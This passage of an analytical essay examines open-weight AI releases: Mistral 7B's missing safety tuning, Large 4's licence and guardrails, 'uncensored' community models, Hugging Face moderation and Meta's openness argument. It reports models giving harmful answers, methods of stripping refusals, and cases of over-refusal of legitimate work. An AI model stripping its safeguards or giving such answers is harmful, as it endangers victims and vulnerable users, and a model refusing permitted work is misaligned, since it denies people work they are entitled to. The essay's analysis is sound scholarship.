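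In the same essay, Mistral announced that it would sell proprietary models alongside the open ones. The Decoder reported that a leaked letter to investors had already raised the possibility of charging for the best models.

### "It does not have any moderation mechanisms"

Mistral AI released a base model and Mistral 7B Instruct, a version it fine-tuned on public Hugging Face datasets to follow instructions. In the model card, *Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1*, the company called the Instruct version "a quick demonstration" that the base model was easy to fine-tune. It added that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms" and that it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

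Mistral did not give this warning at first. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, asked the model 178 questions and posted the answers on Twitter. Archived copies of the release page show that Mistral added the notice some time later, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. Mistral also added the model card's notice after the release.

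In October, the technical paper *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) proposed an optional system prompt as a substitute for safety tuning. A system prompt is a standing instruction that an application places before whatever the user types. Mistral's version told the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's own test set. The team did not report how many it declined without the prompt, so the result does not show how much the prompt contributed.

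The prompt made the model slightly less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of ten, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With Meta's system prompt for Llama 2 instead, it scored 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also asked both companies' chat models how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds. Both models answered correctly when the system prompts were off. Meta's prompt had therefore triggered the false refusal, so the example is weak evidence about the safety tuning in Llama 2's weights.

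Jiang and colleagues also showed that the model could moderate content by sorting prompts and its own answers into acceptable ones and several harmful categories. On a set with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts, it wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of the acceptable prompts and missed fewer than 1 per cent of the adversarial ones. Developers could choose which categories to block. Both tools worked well in Mistral's tests, but using them was optional.

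### The criticism

When Röttger and 404 Media tested the model, it gave detailed answers about killing a spouse, suicide and obtaining the ingredients of crack cocaine. It also discussed the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. Its responses were inconsistent. It explained how to attack a woman in the street but refused to explain how to beat one's wife and recommended a therapist instead.

Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit "from the get go". He thought the well-funded company had a particular duty to do this because it was presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, "where safety was a key design principle". Mistral did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

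Others liked the model for the same reason. 404 Media reported praise from supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of how language models use retrieved text, used Mistral 7B to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, partly because of its "light safety alignment". More heavily safety-tuned models sometimes refused to rewrite articles on subjects such as the development of nuclear bombs or the life of Adolf Hitler, but Mistral 7B never did.

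### How well the defences hold up

Mistral's notice for the base model, in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1*, reads that it is a pretrained base model "and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The "therefore" is fair, and the Llama 2 base models had no safety tuning either. The defence doesn't cover Mistral 7B Instruct, however, which Mistral had trained to do what people ask. Leaving refusals out of that training was a choice, or a task the company had not got round to. (404 Media called the model a chatbot but used the base model's name, so it is unclear which version gave which answer.)

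An untuned model is also probably not neutral. When 404 Media asked why Jewish people should be kept out of higher education, the model answered that the premise was wrong, but it produced arguments in favour of ethnic cleansing in the Yugoslav wars. That difference could have arisen without anyone at Mistral intending it, because a model picks up such leanings from its training text and they remain if the developer adds no safeguards.

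Mistral's stronger argument is that safeguards belong in the application. A homework helper for children and a tool for analysing malware need different rules, and the developer of each knows more about its users than the model's maker does. A case from July 2026 supports this. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with the help of two Anthropic models. These refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

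But the argument holds only if a responsible developer has built an application around the model. Someone who runs the weights at home is their own developer and can leave the system prompt blank. Safety tuning would not stop a determined person either, but it does give everyone else a safer default. Mistral's figures suggest that such a default would have reduced the model's performance only slightly. Meta had used context distillation to train the effect of a similar instruction into Llama 2-Chat, and Mistral could have done the same and still offered the untuned version to people who wanted it.

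404 Media agreed that the information was already on the internet, but noted that search engines handle the same question differently. A Google search for how to kill one's wife first returns a domestic violence hotline. This shows that society has come to accept some filtering, but neither Röttger nor 404 Media measured whether Mistral 7B made any crime more likely. The marginal risk was probably small in 2023, because Llama 2's much larger base models had been public since July. The argument that the information is already available suits a small model that repeats information from its training data, but works less well for one that can find new flaws in software, as Mistral's later models could.

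### The same cause, opposite choices

| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Mistral 7B (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Democratizing access", with wider economic benefits | An alternative to an "oligopoly", with control for developers |
| Access | Contact details and acceptance of the licence | Direct download |
| Licence | Meta's own, with forbidden uses and a limit on very large companies | Apache 2.0 |
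| Training of the chat version | Safety examples and human feedback | Public instruction datasets, no safety tuning |
| Safety testing | More than 350 red-teamers, results published with the model | None published at release, 175 prompts in October |
| Base model | Published without safety tuning | Published without safety tuning |

Both companies promised to widen access to AI and loosen the hold of a few firms, so a general commitment to openness was evidently compatible with either set of choices. In an online comparison where people picked the better of two anonymous answers, Mistral's chat model had won 5,020 times by 6 October, against 4,143 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The lack of safety tuning had not deterred these volunteers, although they were judging general usefulness rather than safety.

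Mistral's more specific language fits its choices better. A company that regards a provider's refusals as a form of censorship and wants developers to set their own guardrails has a reason to release a model without any. Yet Mistral presented the missing safeguards as unfinished work, and a new team with three months to produce its first model may have had other priorities. The licence also suited Mistral's business, because a start-up with no customers needs people to try its product, and the Apache licence puts few restrictions on its use.

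### Open and closed models, 2024 to 2026

Mistral soon carried out its plan to charge for its best work. It did not publish the weights of Mistral Large, its February 2024 flagship, and it released those of the next version, Large 2, under a research licence. It often released smaller models under Apache 2.0. *Mistral AI*, an overview of the company on systems-analysis.ru, recommends the term "open-weight" for this mixture because "open source" does not describe all of it.

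The flagship returned to permissive terms in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced a family of models, all under Apache 2.0, that "puts AI in people's hands". The family included Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral still gave no information about the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning. In April 2026 the company released Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence, according to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*.

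Mistral also kept developing safeguards for applications. In August 2026 it introduced Shieldstral, an open model that checks prompts and answers against rules its operator writes in plain language. *Hannibal Mistral*, an outside test from 2026, found that the refusals of the company's recent general models were still easy to overcome, although the models' default behaviour had become somewhat stricter.

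### Large 4: a new licence and built-in refusals

Mistral previewed Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Its announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, promised developers, enterprises and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". Mistral had shifted from complaining about an oligopoly to promoting sovereignty. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers feared losing access to closed models. A US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June, and Stock said nobody could cut off access to published weights in that way.

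Few individuals can use this power directly, because even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four data-centre processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

The licence for Mistral Large 4 was unknown when the preview began. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a French check of the company's claims, noted that Mistral's documentation still listed both weights and licence as "coming soon", while the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times. Mistral eventually chose a modified MIT licence. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that it allows people to use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, including for profit. But a company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if it sells "Model as a Service", meaning hosted access in which customers largely control the inputs, settings or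 training data. A company may build the model into a particular feature of its software without a separate licence. The licence does not specify how freely customers may prompt such a product before it counts as a service.

Like Meta's 700-million-user clause, this restriction protects the developer's business and does nothing about harmful use. It covers only hosting companies, but it has no size threshold. KIberblick points out that it also applies to European hosting firms, which fits poorly with Mistral's promise of European independence. Mistral keeps more of the profits from hosting than it did under Apache 2.0.

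Mistral had changed much more on safety. It now advertised "built-in guardrails" and reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cybersecurity requests across prompts from three public tests, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral still objected to other companies' refusals. Its preview announcement, *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, noted that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws because they declined the task. Mistral argued that organisations should run security work "under their own policies", although it had chosen a default policy of its own for the public weights.

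During the preview, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with less moderation. Antipov reported in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (2026) that Mistral was preparing a separate variant for approved corporate partners, who may use it only on their own systems or on other systems with the owner's consent. Anyone could download Mistral's unmoderated chat model in 2023, but three years later the company was vetting people for the less restricted version.

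The preview was a form of staged release, though there is little sign that the testers could have stopped the full release. Before the testing was complete, Mistral had promised the weights by the end of the month, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October. Mistral then acknowledged that the model might help with real attacks, but reported that the model had refused attempts against live targets in the traffic the company observed. It published the weights anyway and said it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Marginal risk offers some defence of this decision, since two Chinese open models scored higher than Large 4 on the cybersecurity index Mistral cited. But KIberblick observed that people who run the weights themselves will get the promised improvements only if they install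 a new version.

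## Uncensored models and the r/LocalLLaMA community

In May 2023, hobbyists were publishing altered versions of other developers' models that seldom refused a request. They called these models "uncensored" and offered the lack of refusals as a reason to download them. When Mistral published a chat model without safety tuning four months later, it described the missing safeguards as unfinished work.

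### How "uncensored" became a selling point

Eric Hartford, a software engineer, admired ChatGPT but grew frustrated when it refused to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds. After Microsoft laid him off, he retrained a LLaMA-based chat model to refuse less and released it as WizardLM-Uncensored, as Thompson reported in *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (2023). Despite its name, the model still declined some prompts in tests by The New York Times, including one about building a bomb, but it answered others that ChatGPT refused.

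Hartford warned in the model card for a larger version, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, that the model had "no guardrails". He wrote that users were responsible for whatever they did with it, just as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car. Mistral added a similar notice to its own model a few months later, only after a researcher criticised the model.

Others made the same appeal to ordinary users. Age of AI, a venture capital firm in Texas, built FreedomGPT, an alternative to ChatGPT without its filters. The firm's founder, John Arrow, said in an interview quoted by Relevant magazine that talking to a language model should be like talking to "your own brain or a close friend". He argued that refusing or judging users would have a chilling effect on how they used the model.

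About 13,500 people helped develop Open Assistant, a chatbot released in April 2023 that used existing models, including the leaked LLaMA. The project's paper was titled *OpenAssistant Conversations – Democratizing Large Language Model Alignment*. Alignment here means training a model to behave as people intend, which includes deciding what it should refuse. Wide participation did not settle who would make those rules, and the volunteers could not agree on whether refusals were a defect. Andreas Köpf, the team lead, told Thompson that an early safety system had blocked some answers to legitimate questions. Some leaders still wanted moderation, while one participant argued that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if a user asked.

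Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose staff had signed Meta's statement of support for open models, paid for the computing power to train Dolphin, another of Hartford's models. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, the firm described the money as a grant rather than an investment. Hartford said the firm had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it in the model card.

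*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories of apparently uncensored text models on Hugging Face as of September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These were less than half a per cent of the models on the site. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the models may not have had their safeguards removed. Using a different method, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed redistributions.

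### Whose computer and whose values

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford wrote in a May 2023 post that 404 Media quoted. He expected the same of a model as of his toaster, car and knife. The argument is convincing when the answer affects only the person who asked for it, as with the foul-mouthed "roast" that Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to decline.

Hartford also complained that safety tuning imposes one company's values. He thought ChatGPT followed American popular culture and American law, with "a liberal and progressive political bias". Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model", he wrote, and even if there were a single correct idea of alignment, there was no reason it should be OpenAI's. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI had made a similar case for letting people in Vietnam build their own AI.

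Some people who objected to corporate refusals still accepted other limits on AI. Discussing the leaked Google memo in *Much ado about *censored*, ekj (2023) distinguished between holding AI back to prevent runaway self-improvement and refusing topics that an American corporation considers bad for its shareholders. The commenter wanted open models as a check on such refusals.

Hartford did not oppose all safeguards. He told 404 Media that alignment "belongs in the hands of the service providers", so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood and Disney could each have an AI that suited them. Mistral similarly said that application developers should set their own guardrails.

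This argument differs from the one about his computer, because someone using Disney's chatbot would face Disney's refusals instead of OpenAI's and still have no say in them.

As with Mistral 7B, fewer refusals did not make these models neutral. When 404 Media asked why some races have lower IQs, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the topic controversial but said there was "some evidence" for the claim. Dolphin replied that scientific research did not support it. Hartford had released both models as alternatives to heavily restricted chatbots, yet their answers conflicted. A religious or political group that wanted a model to reflect its values would have to train it to do so.

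### What members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted

Hartford and Arrow were promoting their own products. Evidence about a wider group comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own hardware. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, posted between 10 March 2023, a week after LLaMA leaked, and 30 January 2025.

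Software grouped the posts into 56 topics, and the team chose 23 as relevant to its questions. The team then closely read 134 heavily discussed posts from those topics, along with 2,270 comments. One researcher labelled passages by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

The results cover only one forum, and one person coded the data. Reddit's users tend to be younger and male, and the team had no systematic information about who the forum's members were. The paper also gives a second sample size of 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The smaller comment count might include only the comments that the researcher labelled, but that would not explain the difference in the number of posts.

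Refusals were only one of the members' concerns. The researcher used labels about tinkering 284 times, cost 144 times and privacy 129 times, compared with 42 for role-play and 34 for censorship. Members liked that a model on their own machine would not change without warning or send their data to a company. One member was working on a therapy tool and needed to protect patients' privacy. The counts depend partly on the choice of threads, so they do not measure how common each view was across the forum.

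The label "democratization" appears only nine times. In the example given, a member welcomed open models because they kept OpenAI from monopolising the technology. Lee and colleagues conclude that open models worked "less as vehicles for democratization and more as tools for autonomy". Members mostly wanted control over their own use of AI, and they could want that without expecting a say in how Meta or Mistral was run.

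### Purists and pragmatists

Members disagreed over what counts as open source AI. Those whom Lee and colleagues call purists wanted to protect the term, but their standards differed. Some wanted the code and training data as well as the weights, so that others could rebuild the model. One of them, a researcher, complained that no paper since transformers, the design behind today's language models, had been replicable.

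Other purists started from software licences, which have never required a program's icons or artwork to be open as long as users can substitute their own. They treated model weights the same way, so by their standard a company could call a system open source if it published the code for running the model but none of the weights.

The pragmatists judged a release by what they could do with it. They could not afford to retrain a large model, so one called its source "economically useless" and considered the weights far more valuable. Restrictive licences bothered them little, because few individuals or ordinary businesses would ever reach the commercial limits. One asked the critics to be more grateful, since Meta owed nobody its models and many projects depended on them.

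That attitude may help explain why hobbyists kept building on Llama despite the Open Source Initiative's objections to its licence. The pragmatists understood that Meta gained from outsiders' work, as Luke Sernau had argued in his memo at Google, and they accepted the exchange as long as they benefited too. Some sold customised models or helped businesses run them.

### Safety rules as a threat

Members discussed regulation more than any other open-source issue (85 of 314 labels). Critics saw "safety" as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to their own advantage. They feared that only large companies would keep access to good training data, and objected to California's SB 1047 bill because they thought its "kill switch" requirement was incompatible with open distribution.

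Some members thought that publishing weights could defeat such laws in advance. Once the models were in circulation, one wrote, "enforcement becomes pointless". This conflicts with democratizing governance, because a company that publishes a model's weights takes much of the decision away from voters who later want to restrict it.

The members who defended free fine-tuning saw little risk of misuse. They argued that bad actors would exist with or without language models, and that a ban would drive people from reputable websites to "a random torrent", where files might be less safe. Regulators should consider this practical drawback of a ban. But an estimate of marginal risk would need to establish whether a model lets more people commit fraud, or lets the same people defraud more victims, and the argument that bad actors would exist anyway does not address either question.

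Opinion appears less uniform in the coding, which has 14 labels for high perceived risk and 14 for low. However, the example of high perceived risk is about companies that sell AI companions, and the member worried about isolation and data harvesting rather than models without safeguards.

### Fiction, role-play and usefulness

Members described the safety filters of closed models as "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to a dull knife. According to Lee and colleagues, people used uncensored models to write horror stories and engage in erotic role-play. Members defended this role-play as an outlet and a safer alternative to conventional pornography. One woman preferred it because she found pornography too focused on men and lacking in emotion.

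Of the 42 labels about role-play, 24 were favourable. Five were for criticisms of its quality, including one from a member who missed writing with another human. Two were about risks, including one member's warning that a compliant partner could distort a person's view of other people.

Adult fiction about invented characters is a strong case for fewer refusals. A company may refuse to produce it to protect its reputation, which Thompson noted was a much greater concern for large AI firms than for independent developers. The refusal may suit the company's product without preventing any harm.

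The claim that refusals make models less capable has weaker support. One forum member wrote that "uncensored allows for better reasoning", arguing that blocking sexual material makes a model represent people less accurately. In experiments with Llama 2, Meta had found more false refusals but no drop in average helpfulness, which supports the complaints about refusals but not the claim that models become less capable overall.

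### Harm to other people

Hartford's comparison with household objects leaves out people who never chose to use the model. A notice that makes the user responsible does little for the victim of a scam unless somebody can identify that user. This is hard when the model runs on a private computer, because its developer cannot see what people ask.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigated the use of uncensored models in cybercrime and warned that they could produce scams and malware. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended such models, and classified 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model made these judgements and no human checked their accuracy. A public project is also not evidence that anyone has been harmed. The figures show an interest in misuse, but not how much crime the models add.

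WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026), an NPR report, found mostly anecdotal evidence of what people did with altered models. A participant in an extremist chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, worried less about the information than about the encouragement a cheerful chatbot could give an isolated person. Users themselves may also need protection. When a reporter for 404 Media asked Dolphin about suicide, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when he insisted.

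Hartford told 404 Media that he was not adding dangerous knowledge, because "the information is already in the base model". This is a fair point about information, but it does not address Hunter's worry about encouragement, since a safety-tuned model may contain the same facts and still direct someone in distress towards help.

Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, expected some misuse but thought the benefits outweighed it. He told Thompson that the harm in fake news comes from distribution, since 10,000 false articles on his hard drive would hurt nobody, and that platforms such as Facebook should therefore deal with the problem. His argument works best for public disinformation. A platform's moderators are less likely to stop a telephone scam, and they cannot intervene in a private conversation between a person and a model at home.

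In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had OpenAI's model write both his critics' objections and the replies because, he explained, his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery". One objection was that if every interest group deserves a model, an extremist group can claim one too. The reply was that extremists are a matter for law enforcement, and it warned against suppressing speech. Hartford judged his own side "stronger and, of course, correct".

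Uncensored models have legitimate uses in security work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Hunter said police might use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. These uses require some people, but not necessarily everyone, to have access to models that refuse less.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals from models, told NPR that he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what AI may discuss. He predicted that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". Mistral's Large 4 is an example of such unequal access, since vetted companies and state authorities tested a less restricted version than the public received. But removing refusals from a public model does not give its users a leading laboratory's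 computing power or best models, so much of the inequality would remain.

### Images of children and copies that persist

Modified image models have caused a more clearly documented harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI. According to Cyber Daily, Australia's online safety regulator said that people there had downloaded models from sites such as Hugging Face to make this material, some of it depicting real children.

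The defence of private fiction does not extend to these images, because a real child whose likeness appears in one is harmed even if its maker never shares it. Most of the forum's arguments were about text, and the counts of uncensored models from 2025 and 2026 also covered text models. The objection shows that a general right to run any model without restrictions would go too far, though it does not show that every model that writes an explicit story is dangerous.

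Altered models are as hard to withdraw as the originals, and removing one repository does little to make a popular one unavailable. Each uncensored model had been redistributed in compressed form an average of 2.4 times, mostly by people other than its maker. After an account with 936 redistributed models disappeared from Hugging Face, 10a Labs reported that copies persisted elsewhere.

Many in the community valued this permanence because it protected them if a company changed its mind. Hartford went further and told Thompson that nobody could stop uncensored AI, any more than they could have stopped the printing press or the car. He conceded that people might have delayed those inventions by "another decade or two". A delay of that length would matter a great deal. If a model is nearly impossible to control after release, its developer has more reason to test it beforehand.

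### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face had to decide which of these models to host. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes the site as the main hub for people and organisations that share the goal of "democratizing" AI. Its content policy, in the clauses reproduced by ConductAtlas, prohibits hate speech, terrorist content, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "created without explicit consent". These clauses do not require a model to refuse anything, and the site hosts thousands of models whose makers advertise that they rarely refuse.

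Hugging Face based its rules on consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy* applied this principle to both what users see and how the site's content represents people. In its earlier *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company recognised a host's responsibility for harm it might amplify. It planned to consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Under this approach, the site can host a model for horror fiction but not one made to undress a particular actress without her consent.

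Anyone can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion. Other users can then see and dispute the complaint, though a person whose likeness has been abused may not want the added attention.

The distinction between a model and its use is harder to apply when a model can imitate a real person. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had copied such models to Hugging Face from Civitai, another model-sharing site. Hugging Face's policy did not clearly forbid these models, because they produce sexual images only if someone asks for them. Other models plainly violated the policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some after receiving links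 to them but left others online.

Hugging Face later changed its terms under pressure from eSafety, the Australian regulator, after the two discussed compliance with Australian law. eSafety announced the change in November 2025. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual abuse material or material that supports terrorism. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can take action if it does not. Hartford's notice had placed responsibility on the user alone, whereas the new terms also make the publisher responsible for some foreseeable misuse.

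Enforcement on Hugging Face remained weak. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site made fake nude images without users having to bypass a safeguard. According to MLex, the European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to its rules for online platforms and to parts of the EU's AI Act that would take effect on 2 August.

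## Meta's case for open source AI and the fights over regulation

By late 2023, governments were considering whether to limit publication of the most capable models' weights. Supporters and critics of open release brought their arguments to that debate, and in July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the best-known case for openness. Two years later, Meta was keeping its strongest model's weights private.

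### Two positions in late 2023

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that developers should not publish some future models, "at least not initially". Elizabeth Seger had also led the paper that separated the four meanings of democratizing AI. She and her new co-authors accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. They worried that later models might help people without expertise to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

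Advocates of open models often point to open source software, where many users find flaws, maintainers fix them and everyone installs the new version. Seger and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no simple fix. People who run their own copies may never install an improved version, and anyone planning to misuse the model has a reason not to. Users can also remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model to do something new, so a developer's tests before release do not show how altered copies will behave.

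Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider other ways of reaching the same goals, such as releasing a model in stages, giving auditors and researchers special access through the developer's own servers, or involving the public in decisions about AI. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, through liability law or licensing if necessary. The alternatives to open release could provide much of the outside scrutiny that open models allow, but they offer less to someone who wants to be independent of the developer, because whoever grants access can also refuse or revoke it. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives had shortcomings.

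Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, set out the opposing view in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed. The statement agreed that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison" in matters of safety and security, and said it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm.

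Apart from that line, the signatories warned that governments could concentrate power and hurt competition by rushing into the wrong kind of regulation. People sometimes remember the line itself as a claim about concentrated power. A week later, in *A Third Way on AI*, Mark Surman of Mozilla complained that a handful of people decided whom AI would benefit and who could use it, and wrote that "competition is an antidote". His complaint was about governance, but more competition mainly democratizes development, because a larger number of companies can still ignore the public. Surman also wanted more than self-regulation by AI companies, which he said "isn't really governance at all".

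Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed the joint statement, as did Arthur Mensch and two colleagues from Mistral. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative also signed, though his organization had told Meta three months earlier to stop calling Llama 2 open source. They could all sign because the text left "open" undefined and mentioned "a spectrum of approaches". It did not call for publishing the weights of any particular model, and giving auditors access to a closed model could arguably fall within that spectrum. The dispute with Seger's team was therefore narrower than the slogans suggest, and concerned whether some weights should stay private and who should decide.

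### Marginal risk, step by step

A list of possible harms cannot settle that dispute, since people can also do harm with search engines and closed chatbots. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond such existing tools.

The two senators' 2023 letter to Meta gives the example of LLaMA writing a fake note from a son asking for money.

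1. Identify the threat. A fraudster sends such messages to thousands of parents and asks them to transfer money.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Fraudsters already write these messages by hand or copy old ones.
3. Examine the existing defences. Phone companies filter messages, banks delay suspicious payments, and many parents ring their child.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. An open model might let fraudsters write in more languages or tailor each message, so that more of them succeed despite the defences.
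5. Ask how easily people can defend against the addition. A bank can delay a payment regardless of who or what wrote the message, but a filter that looks for familiar wording may need replacing.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the fraudsters would otherwise have used a closed chatbot.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 of these frauds succeed each year without open models and 10,400 would succeed with them. The marginal risk is 400 frauds a year. If banks can adapt their checks to stop 300 of those, 100 remain. The senators' test was not enough because it established only that LLaMA would write the message, which is just the beginning of step 4.

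Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had studied different steps or made different assumptions. For example, one paper may be right about how convincingly a model writes, and another may be right about how well banks stop fraud.

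The method can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Each open model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next, so ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot. The method also leaves open what to do when evidence is missing. Someone who cares most about the benefits of openness will want proof of harm before restricting a model, whereas Seger's team wanted a rigorous risk assessment before anyone published it.

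### Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg called it the first open source model at the frontier of AI and published an essay the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He began with Unix, an operating system that large technology companies once developed in rival closed versions. Linux, which anyone could modify, was cheaper at first and eventually became more advanced and more secure. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in the same way.

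He then argued that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world.

Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to fine-tune models on their own data, keep sensitive information off another company's servers, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its model or its terms. He wrote that they also want to save money, and estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Finally, he wrote that they want to invest in whatever will become the long-term standard. Members of r/LocalLLaMA gave several of the same reasons for running their own models. All of these reasons concern the use and development of AI.

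Zuckerberg was frank about how Meta would benefit from releasing its models. He had spent years building apps under Apple's rules and did not want Meta to rely on a competitor's closed AI as well. The title of Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI* gives this motive. To avoid that dependence, Meta needed other companies to build tools and chips that worked well with Llama, and they would do so only if they could use it themselves. He thought Meta would lose little by publishing any one model, because competitors would soon have something similar. Most importantly, Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue, whereas OpenAI would lose revenue by doing the same.

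Mark Zuckerberg came closest to the language of democratization when he argued that open source AI would be good for the world. He said it would give more people the benefits of AI and ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that it would be safer than the alternatives, and divided harms into unintentional and intentional.

Unintentional harms could include bad health advice or, more speculatively, a model pursuing a goal in ways its operators never wanted. Zuckerberg thought open models would be safer in this respect because many people could inspect them. Inspection can plausibly help researchers find flaws, but, as with Llama 2, it does little to fix copies already in use.

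On intentional harm, Zuckerberg argued that models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what someone could do with information quickly found through Google, since the models had learned from information on the internet. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, and argued that safety would then depend on the balance of power. If everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could keep criminals in check because they had more computing power. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's systems catch attackers who have smaller ones.

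Zuckerberg's answer to misuse requires large institutions to stay much stronger than everyone else, even though he wanted to prevent a few companies from holding too much power. It works best when defenders can turn extra computing power directly into protection, as when a platform scans posts for spam. But a government cannot stop an outbreak of disease simply by running a model on more processors.

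He also argued that China's spies could probably steal closed models, so secrecy would leave the technology with a few big companies and America's adversaries while start-ups and universities went without. The risk of theft is a good reason to doubt that a closed model will stay secret from a powerful state, but a weaker reason to give the same model to every criminal. Companies could also respond by protecting their weights better.

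Meta's interests are closest to the public's where both want to avoid a gatekeeper. A small business that builds on Llama does not need OpenAI's permission, and its improvements help make Llama the standard, as Meta wants. Meta's interests diverge from the public's when a rival wants the model. Starting with Llama 2, Meta's licences required the largest companies to ask permission. The interests would also diverge if Meta began selling access to its models, because its commercial case for publishing the weights depended on not selling access.

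### The NTIA report

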